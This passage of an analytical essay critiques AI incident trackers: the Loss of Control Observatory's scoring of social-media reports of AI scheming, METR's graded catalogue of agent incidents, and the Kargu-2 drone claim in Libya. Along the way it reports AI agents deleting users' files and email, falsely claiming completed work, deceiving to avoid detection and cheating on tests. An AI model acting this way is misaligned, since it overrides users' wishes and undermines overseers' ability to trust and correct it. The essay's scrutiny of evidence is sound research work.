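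The second call receives only a structured list of harms. Mylius withheld the original reports' commentary because he found that it contributed to misclassifications. This is sensible, since an angry article shouldn't raise an injury's severity score, but withholding the commentary may also remove qualifications. If the first call shortens "allegedly caused a stroke" to "stroke", the second will score a stroke. That is a legitimate severity score, but it needs a separate rating of how well the evidence supports the claim.

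The tracker's "confidence" rating measures whether the reports contain enough information for the model to classify the incident reliably, so it is not that separate rating, despite the resemblance. The nine reports on the Spring crash contain enough detail for a model to classify it with great confidence, although their central claim was wrong. A two-line notice in which a regulator confirms that an AI system injured a worker is strong evidence, but it may contain too little detail for the model to choose a category. Filtering the tracker for high confidence will therefore keep the crash and may exclude the injury.

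Mylius checked samples of the labels by hand. In roughly 20% of incidents, the severity score differed by one or two points from the score a person would have given after reading the reports. Disagreement was more common for qualitative harms than for countable ones. A few incidents had much larger gaps, some of which he traced to thin or inconsistent reports. Even a one-point difference can determine whether a record appears in MIT's ready-made search for "severe or catastrophic" harm by malicious actors, which selects records with a score of at least 4 and lists the worst first. The search does not filter by strength of evidence.

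MIT now reports that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This is a reasonable standard for a classifier, but how reassuring it is depends on how well the experts agree, and MIT has left the details to a forthcoming article. Agreement with experts also doesn't show whether the reports are true.

Both Mylius and MIT advise caution with the results. He called the patterns "illustrative", and MIT calls them "indicative" and says that people should validate them through further analysis. The numbers still reach a wide public as trends. TIME, using categories that closely match the tracker's, wrote that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, and it was careful to say "reports". Classification errors alone are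 unlikely to produce an eightfold rise, but changes in what journalists cover and editors look for could produce part of it, just as one editor's search produced the cluster of Kosovo records.

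## The Loss of Control Observatory: scoring screenshots from social media

Unlike the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, the Loss of Control Observatory scores the strength of the evidence for each entry. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. The observatory collects cases in which AI systems acted against their users' wishes, mostly from screenshots that people post on X.

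*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its first five months of results. Mylius also built the labelling tool behind MIT's tracker. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that a system works towards something its user or developer did not want and conceals it. The count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be covert or misaligned, so an agent that openly ignores an order to stop can qualify.

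The Loss of Control Observatory turned to social media because journalists favour stories about deaths and human interest, and an agent that wipes a programmer's files seldom makes the news. It also wanted a signal within hours, whereas a conventional database can take weeks or months to add a report. The AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents the Observatory found.

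### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The count covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and took four steps:

1. **Collection.** The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word linked to scheming or an expression of alarm, and carried an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. **Screening.** A cheap, fast language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything borderline. It kept 183,420.
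3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and gave it a score from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. **Merging.** Software grouped posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The search terms include words as common as "problem" and "glitch", so nearly all the filtering happens in the scoring step, which rejected 99.5% of the posts that reached it.

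Merging posts about the same incident matters because one dramatic story can produce a hundred posts. The largest group held 112 posts about an agent that deleted its owner's email, and the researchers counted it as one incident. But a review of the larger groups split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, although they appear to describe only two events. According to the review's notes, one post is a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another is a follow-up to a second deletion, and a third is a round-up of mishaps with several companies' agents. The first deletion also seems to be one that Fortune covered in July 2025, three months before the collection period began. Three extra incidents hardly change a total of 698, but nobody reviewed the groups with fewer than three posts.

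### What each score means

The scoring instructions define ten levels, condensed here:

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | No connection to scheming: hype, jokes, advertising, hypothetical discussion |
| 1 | A plain error, a misunderstanding, a complaint about political bias, or behaviour the user engineered |
| 2 | A claim of scheming with no evidence attached |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as plausible |
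| 4 | Unusual behaviour with a screenshot or transcript, but incomplete evidence, unclear context or a plausible innocent explanation |
| 5 | Clear evidence, with an innocent explanation less plausible than a scheming-related one; but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor, or the credibility in some doubt |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity |
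| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of behaviour that involves several steps or notable concealment |
| 8 | As 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and concealed behaviour |

Up to level 5, the score rises mainly with the quality of the evidence. From level 6 up, the evidence is already strong, and higher scores mostly reflect more serious behaviour. For example, a user might share a link to a complete chat in which a chatbot falsely claims, once, to have saved a file. The researchers consider such links impossible to doctor, so the evidence is about as strong as it can be, but the post can't score above 6 because the lapse is minor.

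A score of 5 is the hardest to interpret. It can mean good evidence of something trivial, a cropped screenshot of something alarming, or a post whose author the scorer doesn't quite believe. Readers therefore can't use the score to exclude doubtful claims while keeping minor ones. The instructions could have avoided mixing strength of evidence with seriousness, because they include a separate scale for harm.

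Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended the scores as a guide to what deserves further investigation. Combining seriousness and strength of evidence makes sense for that purpose, because an analyst with limited time should start with cases that are both serious and well supported. It causes problems when people treat a score of 5 as the definition of a credible incident and then count the incidents.

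The scale also grades only the claim. The model scores one post at a time, and the researchers remove usernames to protect privacy, so the score doesn't account for the poster's record or access. Nearly all of these sources would be rated F in the Admiralty Code. Outside confirmation can't raise a score either. The only incident to score 8 involved a coding agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of a widely used software library after he rejected its contribution. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which had not called for such a response. This makes it one of the best-documented cases in the collection, but the score doesn't reflect the additional evidence.

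### One point on the scale

Most of the 698 incidents barely qualified:

| Minimum score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |

Raising the threshold by one point would remove 516 incidents, or 74% of the total. Careful people can disagree by more than one point. The researchers had two experts score a set of test posts and asked them to discuss a post only if their scores differed by more than two points.

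The best threshold depends on the reader's purpose. A threshold of 5 suits someone looking for new kinds of misbehaviour to study in a laboratory, while a legislator who wants examples that will stand up to hostile questions might prefer the 30 incidents scored 7 or above. But the headline figure of "nearly 700" doesn't show how much the count depends on this choice. The researchers chart the rise over time only for scores of 5 and above. The same chart for the 182 stronger incidents would show whether the trend holds under a stricter standard.

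### Four ways a screenshot can mislead

The study names four risks to authenticity, each with a safeguard:

- **Doctored screenshots.** The researchers told the model to reject posts that looked like jokes, memes, scams or advertising, and to judge whether the evidence was plausible.
- **False or exaggerated stories around a real screenshot.** The model marks a post down if the context is unclear, and chooses the lower score when it hesitates between two.
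- **Ordinary errors that look like scheming.** When in doubt, the model must treat the behaviour as an error.
- **Experiments presented as real use.** The model flags tests and research demonstrations, and the researchers leave them out. They concede that this sorting is imperfect.

All four safeguards are instructions to a model that is given only the post. They should work well against jokes and careless exaggeration, but they offer little protection against a competent forger, whose screenshot will look as plausible as a real one, or a user who leaves out the earlier instruction that caused the behaviour. The model also sometimes breaks the instructions. It was supposed to give 0 to any post without a transcript, yet the published examples include one that shows an email exchange instead. The researchers judged that exchange authentic, and they may well be right.

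Another weakness is that some of the evidence comes from what AI systems write about themselves. In several published examples, the evidence of motive is a confession that the system wrote after its user confronted it. A chatbot inclined to agree with an angry user might confess whether or not the confession was true, so the confession adds little. Deleted files are much firmer evidence than a system's stated reason for deleting them. The researchers also advise extra caution with incidents that rest mainly on chains of thought, the working notes that some models write before answering, because these notes don't always reflect what produced the answer.

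Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some inauthentic reports will remain and suggest contacting the poster when more certainty is needed. They compare the Observatory to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A single card can't prove that a drug caused a rash, but regulators can use a cluster of cards to decide what to investigate. The comparison is fair for that purpose but weaker as a defence of the totals, partly because people can gain an audience by posting dramatic incidents on X, an incentive that doesn't apply to reports sent to a regulator.

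### What 52 test posts can show

To choose a model for the scoring step, the researchers assembled 52 posts, some showing each type of behaviour and some showing none. Two experts scored all the posts, and nine language models then each scored them three times. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement with the experts' consensus, at 0.77, and was also the most consistent across runs.

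This shows that the model can apply the scale about as a person would, but its kappa of 0.77 against the experts' 0.70 doesn't make it better. The experts' figure measures agreement between individuals, while the model's measures agreement with a consensus, which was usually the average of two scores and therefore less erratic than either. The researchers also picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, and a model chosen this way usually does a little worse on new material. Kappa also doesn't measure how often the model and the experts placed a post on the same side of the line between 4 and 5. It rises when they agree that one post is a joke and another is alarming, but that agreement doesn't help with the borderline posts that make up most of the total.

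A more serious problem, which also affects the OECD's monitor, is that genuine cases are so rare that even a small error rate matters. The model gave 182,525 posts a score below 5. If the number of posts it wrongly passed was just 0.2% of that, about 365 of the 895 posts that passed, or 41%, would be false. False alarms probably attract few copies, so most would remain after merging, and they could make up half of the 698 incidents.

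The test can't rule out an error rate of 0.2%. Even if all 52 posts had deserved rejection and the model had rejected every one, the true rate could still be as high as 5.6% at 95% confidence. To rule out 0.2%, the model would have to judge about 1,500 such posts without a mistake.

The monthly figures set a tighter limit on the error rate. In the first month, 0.21% of the screened posts became incidents. If the error rate was constant, a rate of 0.2% would mean that almost none of that month's 65 incidents were real, which is hard to believe when the published examples include several with detailed logs. So 365 false entries is close to the worst case. Half that rate would still produce about 180, or a quarter of the total. The quickest way to find out would be for people who did not build the system to investigate a random sample of 100 of the 698 incidents, contacting the posters where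 they can. This would estimate the share of false entries to within about ten percentage points.

### The 4.9-fold rise

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The daily average rose from 2.0 to 10.0, far too large a change to be chance. But people were also posting more about AI, so the researchers compared the rise with two other trends on X. Posts that passed the screening step increased 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. Incidents still rose over time in a statistical model that controlled for both trends.

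The comparison makes it unlikely that general chatter explains the rise. False entries are also an unlikely explanation. At a constant error rate, they would grow only as fast as the pool of screened posts, 1.7-fold, and so would hide part of a real increase. But neither comparison measures how much people were using AI agents, which is the exposure that matters here. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people choose to report, and a greater tendency to misbehave as possible causes, and conclude that their method can't separate them. They add that estimating the tendency to misbehave would require the total number of interactions, which only developers know.

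Some press coverage confused the number of reports, which the study had measured, with the frequency of scheming. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that AI models were scheming against users "nearly five times as often as they did in October". The same article quoted Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen, who expected hyperbolic marketing to lead more people to use the technology for riskier tasks. If that is happening, the number of incidents would rise even if the systems had not changed.

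### Did one new tool cause it?

The best-known criticism of the study comes from Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, who devoted a podcast episode to it in April 2026. According to Summify's *Can AI “Scheme”?*, an AI-written summary of the episode, Newport attributed the rise mainly to OpenClaw, a free tool for running an AI agent on one's own computer. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes people using it to send email, manage calendars and book flights from chat apps. Newport argued that amateurs were giving loosely guarded agents access to their files and accounts, then tweeting about the predictable results. He dated the launch to 25 January 2026, just before the count climbed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues date the release to November 2025, probably counting from the tool's first version rather than from its sudden popularity.

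Newport also pointed to a spike around 22 to 24 February, when a post by Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, went viral. Her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her inbox, and she could not stop it from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026), a cybersecurity news site, quotes her as saying she had to "RUN to my Mac mini" to stop it.

Part of this criticism is wrong, because the researchers merged the 112 posts generated by Yue's story into a single incident in the count of 698. A viral post can still inflate the count by prompting others to share their own screenshots, which merging cannot correct.

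The argument about the tool itself is much stronger, but it doesn't contradict the count. If thousands of people began running badly protected agents in late January, more agents really did delete things against their owners' wishes. The argument does undermine the inference that AI systems were becoming more inclined to scheme. The researchers list OpenClaw among the releases that coincided with the rise, so the two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. They could easily test Newport's explanation by removing every incident involving OpenClaw and seeing how much of the 4.9-fold rise remained, because the scoring model already records which AI products each post mentions.

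Newport's deeper objection is that language models produce text that resembles a plan without checking it against goals or rules, so "scheming" misdescribes failures of an unsuitable tool. This is a reasonable reading of many individual incidents, but as a general account of what agents can do, it is hard to reconcile with the evidence, cited by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, that agents can complete steadily longer tasks. The researchers concede that the more severe harms in their data, such as deleted databases, might be better explained by poor understanding of instructions. A single score can't record both high confidence that a deletion happened and low confidence about its motive.

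### The count since March

The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and its total had reached 1,664 by 9 August, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) led with the record and the near doubling from June.

Both are accurate, but June was a low point. July's 306 incidents averaged 9.9 a day, slightly below the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The record is the average of 11.3 a day over the 30 days to 7 August, which is 8% above March. The daily rate had roughly halved between March and June before recovering. It is unlikely that people used AI agents half as much in June, or that the agents misbehaved half as often and then got worse again. The swing suggests that much of the count depends on what people choose to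 post, or on how the Observatory gathers posts.

Reports also differ on the period the count covers. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) attributes more than 1,600 incidents to 2026 alone, as does the Chinese headline. The article under that headline gives only an end date. The original study began counting in October 2025.

The July figures then entered another tracker. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) combines the month's 300 or so scored screenshots into one narrative record with no score. The record's explanation refers to "multiple realized harms", although the Observatory said that most of its incidents had not caused major harm.

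Comparing totals across trackers is no more useful. Atherton's list has 148 records for May to July, fewer than half the number the Observatory counted in July alone, but the two collections use different inclusion criteria, so the ratio doesn't show which is more complete.

### METR's catalogue

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has a much smaller collection of the same kind of behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. None comes from a trawl of strangers' screenshots:

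| Origin | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (safety documents published with its models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR grades each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Both scales have four tiers, which METR defines by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within their task, and the highest tier covers agents that resist an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

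These definitions are more concrete than the Observatory's "more severe" or "more clearly strategic", because a security team can work out whether its routine monitoring would have caught an incident. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. Under these definitions, routine monitoring could still have caught all 44, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

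Both of METR's scales measure severity, not the quality of the evidence. METR has transcripts for its own 18 tests, but for many of the public cases it has only a short description by the developer, which it admits makes grading harder. The chart doesn't distinguish tiers based on full transcripts from tiers based on short descriptions.

Still, developers' reports are generally better evidence than a screenshot that the events happened, because developers hold the logs and have little reason to invent embarrassing stories about their own products. They have more reason to leave such stories out. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report, and the Observatory has called on companies to monitor and disclose serious cases.

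METR also selected its incidents deliberately. It found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. The 44 incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, or which company's agents do so most. Nearly half of them come from Anthropic because it publishes detailed accounts of its models' misconduct. Ranking companies by number of incidents would place a developer that published nothing among the safest.

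## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya and the trackers of AI deployment

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives at a target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. In May and June 2021, news outlets around the world reported that Kargu-2s had attacked people in Libya the year before, perhaps with nobody in control, which would have been the first known attack of its kind. The claim now appears in a database of AI incidents and in a list of weapons in service. It comes almost entirely from two sentences in a United Nations report.

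### Two sentences in 548 pages

In 2020 Libya's Government of National Accord, which the UN recognised and Turkey armed, drove Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli. A panel of six experts was looking for breaches of a UN arms embargo at the time. In its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), the Panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". As examples of such systems it gave the Kargu-2, which the Turkish company STM makes, and other loitering munitions. Loitering munitions circle over an area until they have something to strike. The Panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

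The Panel claimed less than many readers assumed. The "or" means that ordinary armed drones may have done all the hunting. "Without requiring" a data link describes how the weapons were set up, and they may still have had a link. A drone flying without one also may not have chosen its own target, because an operator can pick out a truck on a screen and let the drone finish its dive after the signal drops. The word "find" suggests that the Panel meant more than this, but the Panel described no case of a drone finding anyone.

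The Panel also did not date the attacks, placing them only some time after 27 March 2020, when the government announced its offensive. The Panel's table of arms transfers gives 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2.

One footnote covers the whole discussion of how the war changed. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two publications from research institutes, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary, so a reader can't tell which of these supports the two sentences. The Panel set itself a much stricter test for attacks on civilians with explosive weapons. There it required at least three kinds of source, such as eyewitnesses, recovered fragments and another organisation's investigation. (Even that test has a flaw, because the Panel defined its standard of proof as both "reasonable grounds to believe" and "beyond a reasonable doubt",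 which are very different thresholds.)

The looser treatment makes sense because the passage was meant to illustrate how breaches of the embargo had affected the war, and shipping drones breaches an embargo whether or not anyone uses their autonomous mode. The Panel's list of letters to companies does not include STM, and Turkey had answered only three of the Panel's 11 most recent letters. The Panel therefore had little reason to investigate the claim that made headlines and little chance of checking it.

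### How the press reported it

The report came out in March 2021 and attracted little notice. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Zachary Kallenborn and David Hambling with the first coverage of the passage. Kallenborn, a drone researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case. His claim depends on two conditions, that someone was killed and that the attack was autonomous.

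Other writers kept both conditions, one or neither. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) kept both, and noted that the Panel had not mentioned casualties. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened with "A drone that can select and engage targets on its own attacked soldiers". Strictly, "on its own" describes only what the drone can do, but most people will read it as describing the attack. A CNET headline, which survives in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, has no "may have". New Zealand's Newshub, in *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021), described killer drones that decide who lives and who dies as "already happening". Both CNET and Newshub dated the attack to March 2020, which the Panel had given only as the month the offensive began.

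None of these stories adds a witness account. The NPR (2021) story also ran on Connecticut Public (2021), and the AI Incident Database has another copy.

An article in The Verge that questioned the story also misread the Panel's report. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case by Rešlová, prints the Panel's paragraphs beside the article. According to The Verge, the drones inflicted "significant casualties" on Haftar's forces. In the Panel's text, the phrase refers to the Pantsir S-1, an air-defence missile system that Haftar's side operated. Crews may well have died with their launchers, but the Panel was describing the loss of equipment.

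### What the maker and the researchers said

STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the drone had attacked on its own and, according to The EurAsian Times, stressed the role of "a manual operator pressing a button". TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes the Turkish defence official Ismail Demir, who said the procedure for giving the final order ruled out an autonomous attack.

An autonomous killing would have caused both men legal and political trouble, so their denials are weak evidence. But STM had a reason to advertise autonomy to its customers. *Robot wars may have started*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports the company's claim that Kargu drones can select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode. The Verge quoted STM's description of onboard algorithms that respond to targets such as "vehicle, person etc."

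The advertisement and the denial can both be true. A weapon may have a mode that its users never switch on, and an operator may press the button at launch, before the drone has chosen a target. Demir was also speaking about the Turkish armed forces, whereas the Panel was writing about forces affiliated with the Libyan government. Only a record of what the operators in Libya did could show whether the drone attacked autonomously there.

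Kallenborn thought the Panel's wording "heavily implies" autonomous use, but he said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, agreed the drone could operate autonomously but was more doubtful that it had. He noted that howitzers and long-range missiles had hit the same troops, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the American military academy at West Point, describes a "possible use".

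Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations wondered why this was news, since armies had used loitering munitions for some time. The Israeli Harpy, designed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dives on any radar it detects. Under a broad definition, both the Harpy and a land mine are autonomous weapons. The definition matters because the Panel's table of arms for the Tripoli government also lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020. The Panel credited "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with helping to defeat the Pantsirs, and the Harpy is designed to destroy air defences. Some of the autonomous attacks in the passage may therefore have been Harpys homing on radar, with no machine learning and no human target.

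Better footage would not have shown whether the drone was used autonomously. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. The same was true of Country A's invented gun turret.

### Four claims, two sets of standards

The story contains four claims, each with weaker evidence than the one before. The grades below are one defensible reading. In the Admiralty Code, the Panel would probably get a B for reliability. Its experts are named and its method is published, but it relied partly on sources it could not name and had trouble getting into Libya.

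| Claim | Admiralty grade | What a careful newsroom could print |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2s were in Libya | B2 | A plain statement, attributed to the Panel |
| Someone used them in attacks | B3 | The same, with the Panel's "or" intact |
| They attacked autonomously | B6 | "May have", with the maker's denial |
| They caused casualties | None: no source made the claim | That the Panel did not mention any |

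The claim that the Kargu-2 was present in Libya gets a 2 because it fits with everything else the Panel found about Turkish shipments, and because the Panel attached no reservation to the entry, although it attached one to another Turkish drone in the same table. The claim that the Kargu-2 was used gets a 3 because the Panel named it only as an example, and only in one of two alternatives joined by "or".

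The code and newspapers handle the autonomy claim differently. A newspaper can print "the UN says a drone may have acted on its own" because that sentence is true whatever happened in Libya. But "may have" fits a 5% chance as well as a 60% one, so the reader learns little. A 6 is more explicit, since it means that nobody has a basis for judging. Officers could still disagree about the grade. One who took STM's brochure as supporting information could defend a 3, and one who took the company's denial as contradicting information could defend a 5. The B in front of the number doesn't help either, because it reflects the Panel's work tracing ships and aircraft, which is little evidence of how well the Panel knew a drone's settings.

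The right of reply gives a newsroom one advantage here over the code, which does not prompt an officer to question anyone. STM's reply was self-interested, but readers learned from it which part of the story the company disputed.

A reporter can say that information about casualties is missing, as the New York Times did, but the code grades only messages, and there is no message about casualties to grade. Without an explicit note that the information was missing, others made inferences. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had died but that the UN experts "imply they likely were" killed.

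The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 121, under the title "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers". "Allegedly" is misplaced because it qualifies the hunting, which is the better-supported claim, and leaves "Autonomous" unqualified. "Remotely" also suggests an operator at the controls. One of the attached reports begins "It has been revealed", although it relies on the same UN report as the New York Times.

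### The Panel's own tables as a deployment tracker

The Panel's arms tables are effectively deployment records, since in each row the Panel reports that a weapon reached one side of the war. The tables follow a published method, and some include labels for certainty. The Panel sorted its findings on ships into confirmed violations, "highly probable" ones and interdictions, where a navy stopped the cargo. For the Anka, a large Turkish armed drone, it reported confidence above 80%, based on images of wreckage.

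The cargo ship Bana shows what the Panel wanted before it would call something confirmed:

1. The ship declared that it was sailing from Turkey to Tunisia, then switched off its tracking signal near Libya. Its speed left more than a day of the voyage unexplained.
2. A fuel receipt put it in the port of Tripoli on 29 January 2020.
3. Three crew members told Italian authorities that Turkish and Libyan soldiers had supervised the unloading of military equipment there.
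4. Photographs by the crew show howitzers and anti-aircraft guns on board, and a Turkish frigate alongside.

These are different kinds of evidence, so a mistake in one would be unlikely to reappear in the others. The Panel also published a count of warning signs for each ship, such as unexplained gaps in tracking, separately from its verdict. The Bana had ten. The Sunrise Ace had only two, but the Panel still counted it as confirmed because footage showed it unloading hundreds of off-road vehicles that Haftar's forces could convert to carry weapons.

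The labels are not perfectly consistent. In the text, the Panel counted five violations at sea and one highly probable one, but its next table, headed "confirmed", lists six ships. One record moved up a grade within two pages without any new evidence. This can happen much more easily when a second tracker copies the list.

Each row in the tables records only a transfer or a training course, not use in combat. The Panel also warned that the country that made a weapon was not necessarily the one that supplied it. It listed an American armoured vehicle as possibly captured from Haftar and left the supplier of the Harpy blank. A tracker that treats "Turkish-made" as "supplied by Turkey" would lose that distinction.

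Aircraft were harder to interpret. The Panel logged 89 flights into Libya by Turkish military cargo planes between May and December 2020 and listed each plane's maximum load, but the actual loads could have been much smaller. After the October ceasefire, some planes might also have arrived empty to take weapons out. The Panel conceded that such flights would look much like deliveries, and asked governments to announce them in advance.

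### Registers, maps and lists of weapons

Government registers of algorithms rely on a different kind of evidence, which comes from the body that runs the system or one close to it. The cities of Amsterdam and Helsinki, the European Union and Chile publish catalogues of public-sector AI systems. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, these describe each system's design, context and impact in some detail. An agency's statement that it operates an algorithm is about the best evidence that the system is in use, since the agency has little to gain from inventing one. The agency is a much weaker source on how well the algorithm works and whom it affects. A register's main weakness is that it omits systems nobody filed.

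The same paper proposes a standard format for recording AI incidents, with 30 fields that include the system's version, purpose and deployer. No field records how strong the evidence is, or whether a system is running or has only been bought.

The anonymous website Artificial Weapons uses a single label for status, which can be ambiguous. Its *KARGU-2* page marks the drone "DEPLOYED" beside the year 2019. The attacks in Libya came a year later, so the label can't refer to them. It could mean a product launch, a delivery to the Turkish army or a first use. The page describes the drone as "reportedly used", but the site's page about STM calls Libya "the first confirmed lethal engagement by an autonomous weapons system". The Panel did not confirm that the attacks killed anyone or that the drone acted autonomously. The STM page also cites the Panel for attacks without "human control", which goes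 further than the missing data link that the Panel described.

### Sales, retirements and secrets

Vendor announcements are the easiest evidence of deployment to find, but they are usually about something other than deployment. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the Kargu can operate in swarms and withstand electronic jamming, and attributes both claims to the drone's manufacturer, STM. A tracker that copied these claims into a "capabilities" column would lose the attribution. Even a signed export contract would establish only that a purchase was made.

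Old records cause the opposite error, in which a claim stays on the list after it has stopped being true. *Where in the World is AI?*, an interactive map that labelled uses of AI as helpful or harmful, had not been updated since 2021 when Agarwal and Nene examined it, and its underlying database was no longer accessible. A visitor could not have checked whether the systems on it still existed. If organisations retire one system in ten each year, an entry from 2021 that nobody has rechecked has a 59% chance of still being correct in 2026 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

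In war, a record can go out of date in weeks. The French edition of the Panel's report (United Nations, 2021) traces one Pantsir launcher that Haftar's forces left behind at an air base on 18 May 2020. Government forces captured it, an armed group in Zuwara took charge of it, and Turkish troops then guarded it at a Tripoli airport before the United States shipped it to another continent. A list that still had it under Haftar would have been wrong about its owner and location.

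A database can count one system several times if the system is renamed. The cargo ship Ana, which delivered weapons in February 2020, reappeared in March as the Pray, with a registration number that had never belonged to any vessel. By September it was called the Vav and had permission for a single voyage, under tow, to be scrapped. A tracker that relied on names would list three ships, all apparently available. AI products also change names and versions, so a deployment record needs an identifier that stays the same after rebranding and the date somebody last confirmed the entry.

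Secrecy is harder to allow for, because the resulting list looks complete. The Panel recorded six flights to Libya by Qatari military cargo planes, the last on 3 June 2020. From that day the planes' transponders were off. A monthly plot of the table would show Qatar's airlift stopping in June, although the flights may have continued undetected. The Panel explained this in a note above the table, but someone copying the table into a spreadsheet would probably leave the note out.

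Autonomous weapons have since produced a larger example. In March 2026 the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw published *AI still not making kill decisions in drone warfare*, an interview in which the drone expert Federico Borsari said that humans still took the decision to strike, "at least based on the evidence we have". The headline omits that qualification. Three months later, New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), based on a Ukrainian defence-industry figure's account of a test two years earlier, in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. If the account is true, the Rudaw headline was already false when it appeared, but Borsari's statement was still correct because he limited it to the available evidence.

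The Ukrainian claim then went through much the same process as the Libyan one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. A day after the story broke, OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) called the reported killings the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still wrote "if confirmed". Two lists now each have a "first confirmed" autonomous killing, four years apart, although neither has been confirmed.

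An intelligence officer with no file on Kokhanovskyy might grade his account F3, compared with B6 for the claim of autonomy in Libya. The Libya grade is weak because a fairly reliable body reported something it was poorly placed to know. Kokhanovskyy says he was close to the event in Ukraine, but he makes drones for a living and has a commercial interest in stories about how deadly they are. A reader can't tell from either grade which problem to look into.

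Most trackers leave a cell blank when they have no record of a system, but how much the blank means depends on how likely the system's use was to become public. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a country has used autonomous drones against people, and only a 10% chance that such use would have become public by now. Finding no record lowers the 50% to about 47%. For a city's face-recognition cameras, which involve public tenders and visible hardware, the chance of discovery might be 90%, and finding no record would lower the 50% to about 9%.

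## Claims of AI-run cyberattacks: sources with an interest in the answer

Like the drone maker Kokhanovskyy, most sources on AI in cyberattacks are close to the event and have something to sell. The firms that find new malware sell protection against it, and usually only the company that runs an AI model can see what a hacker typed into it. A tracker that refused all such sources would have very little to record about AI in cyberattacks, so trackers need a way to grade them.

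### PromptLock

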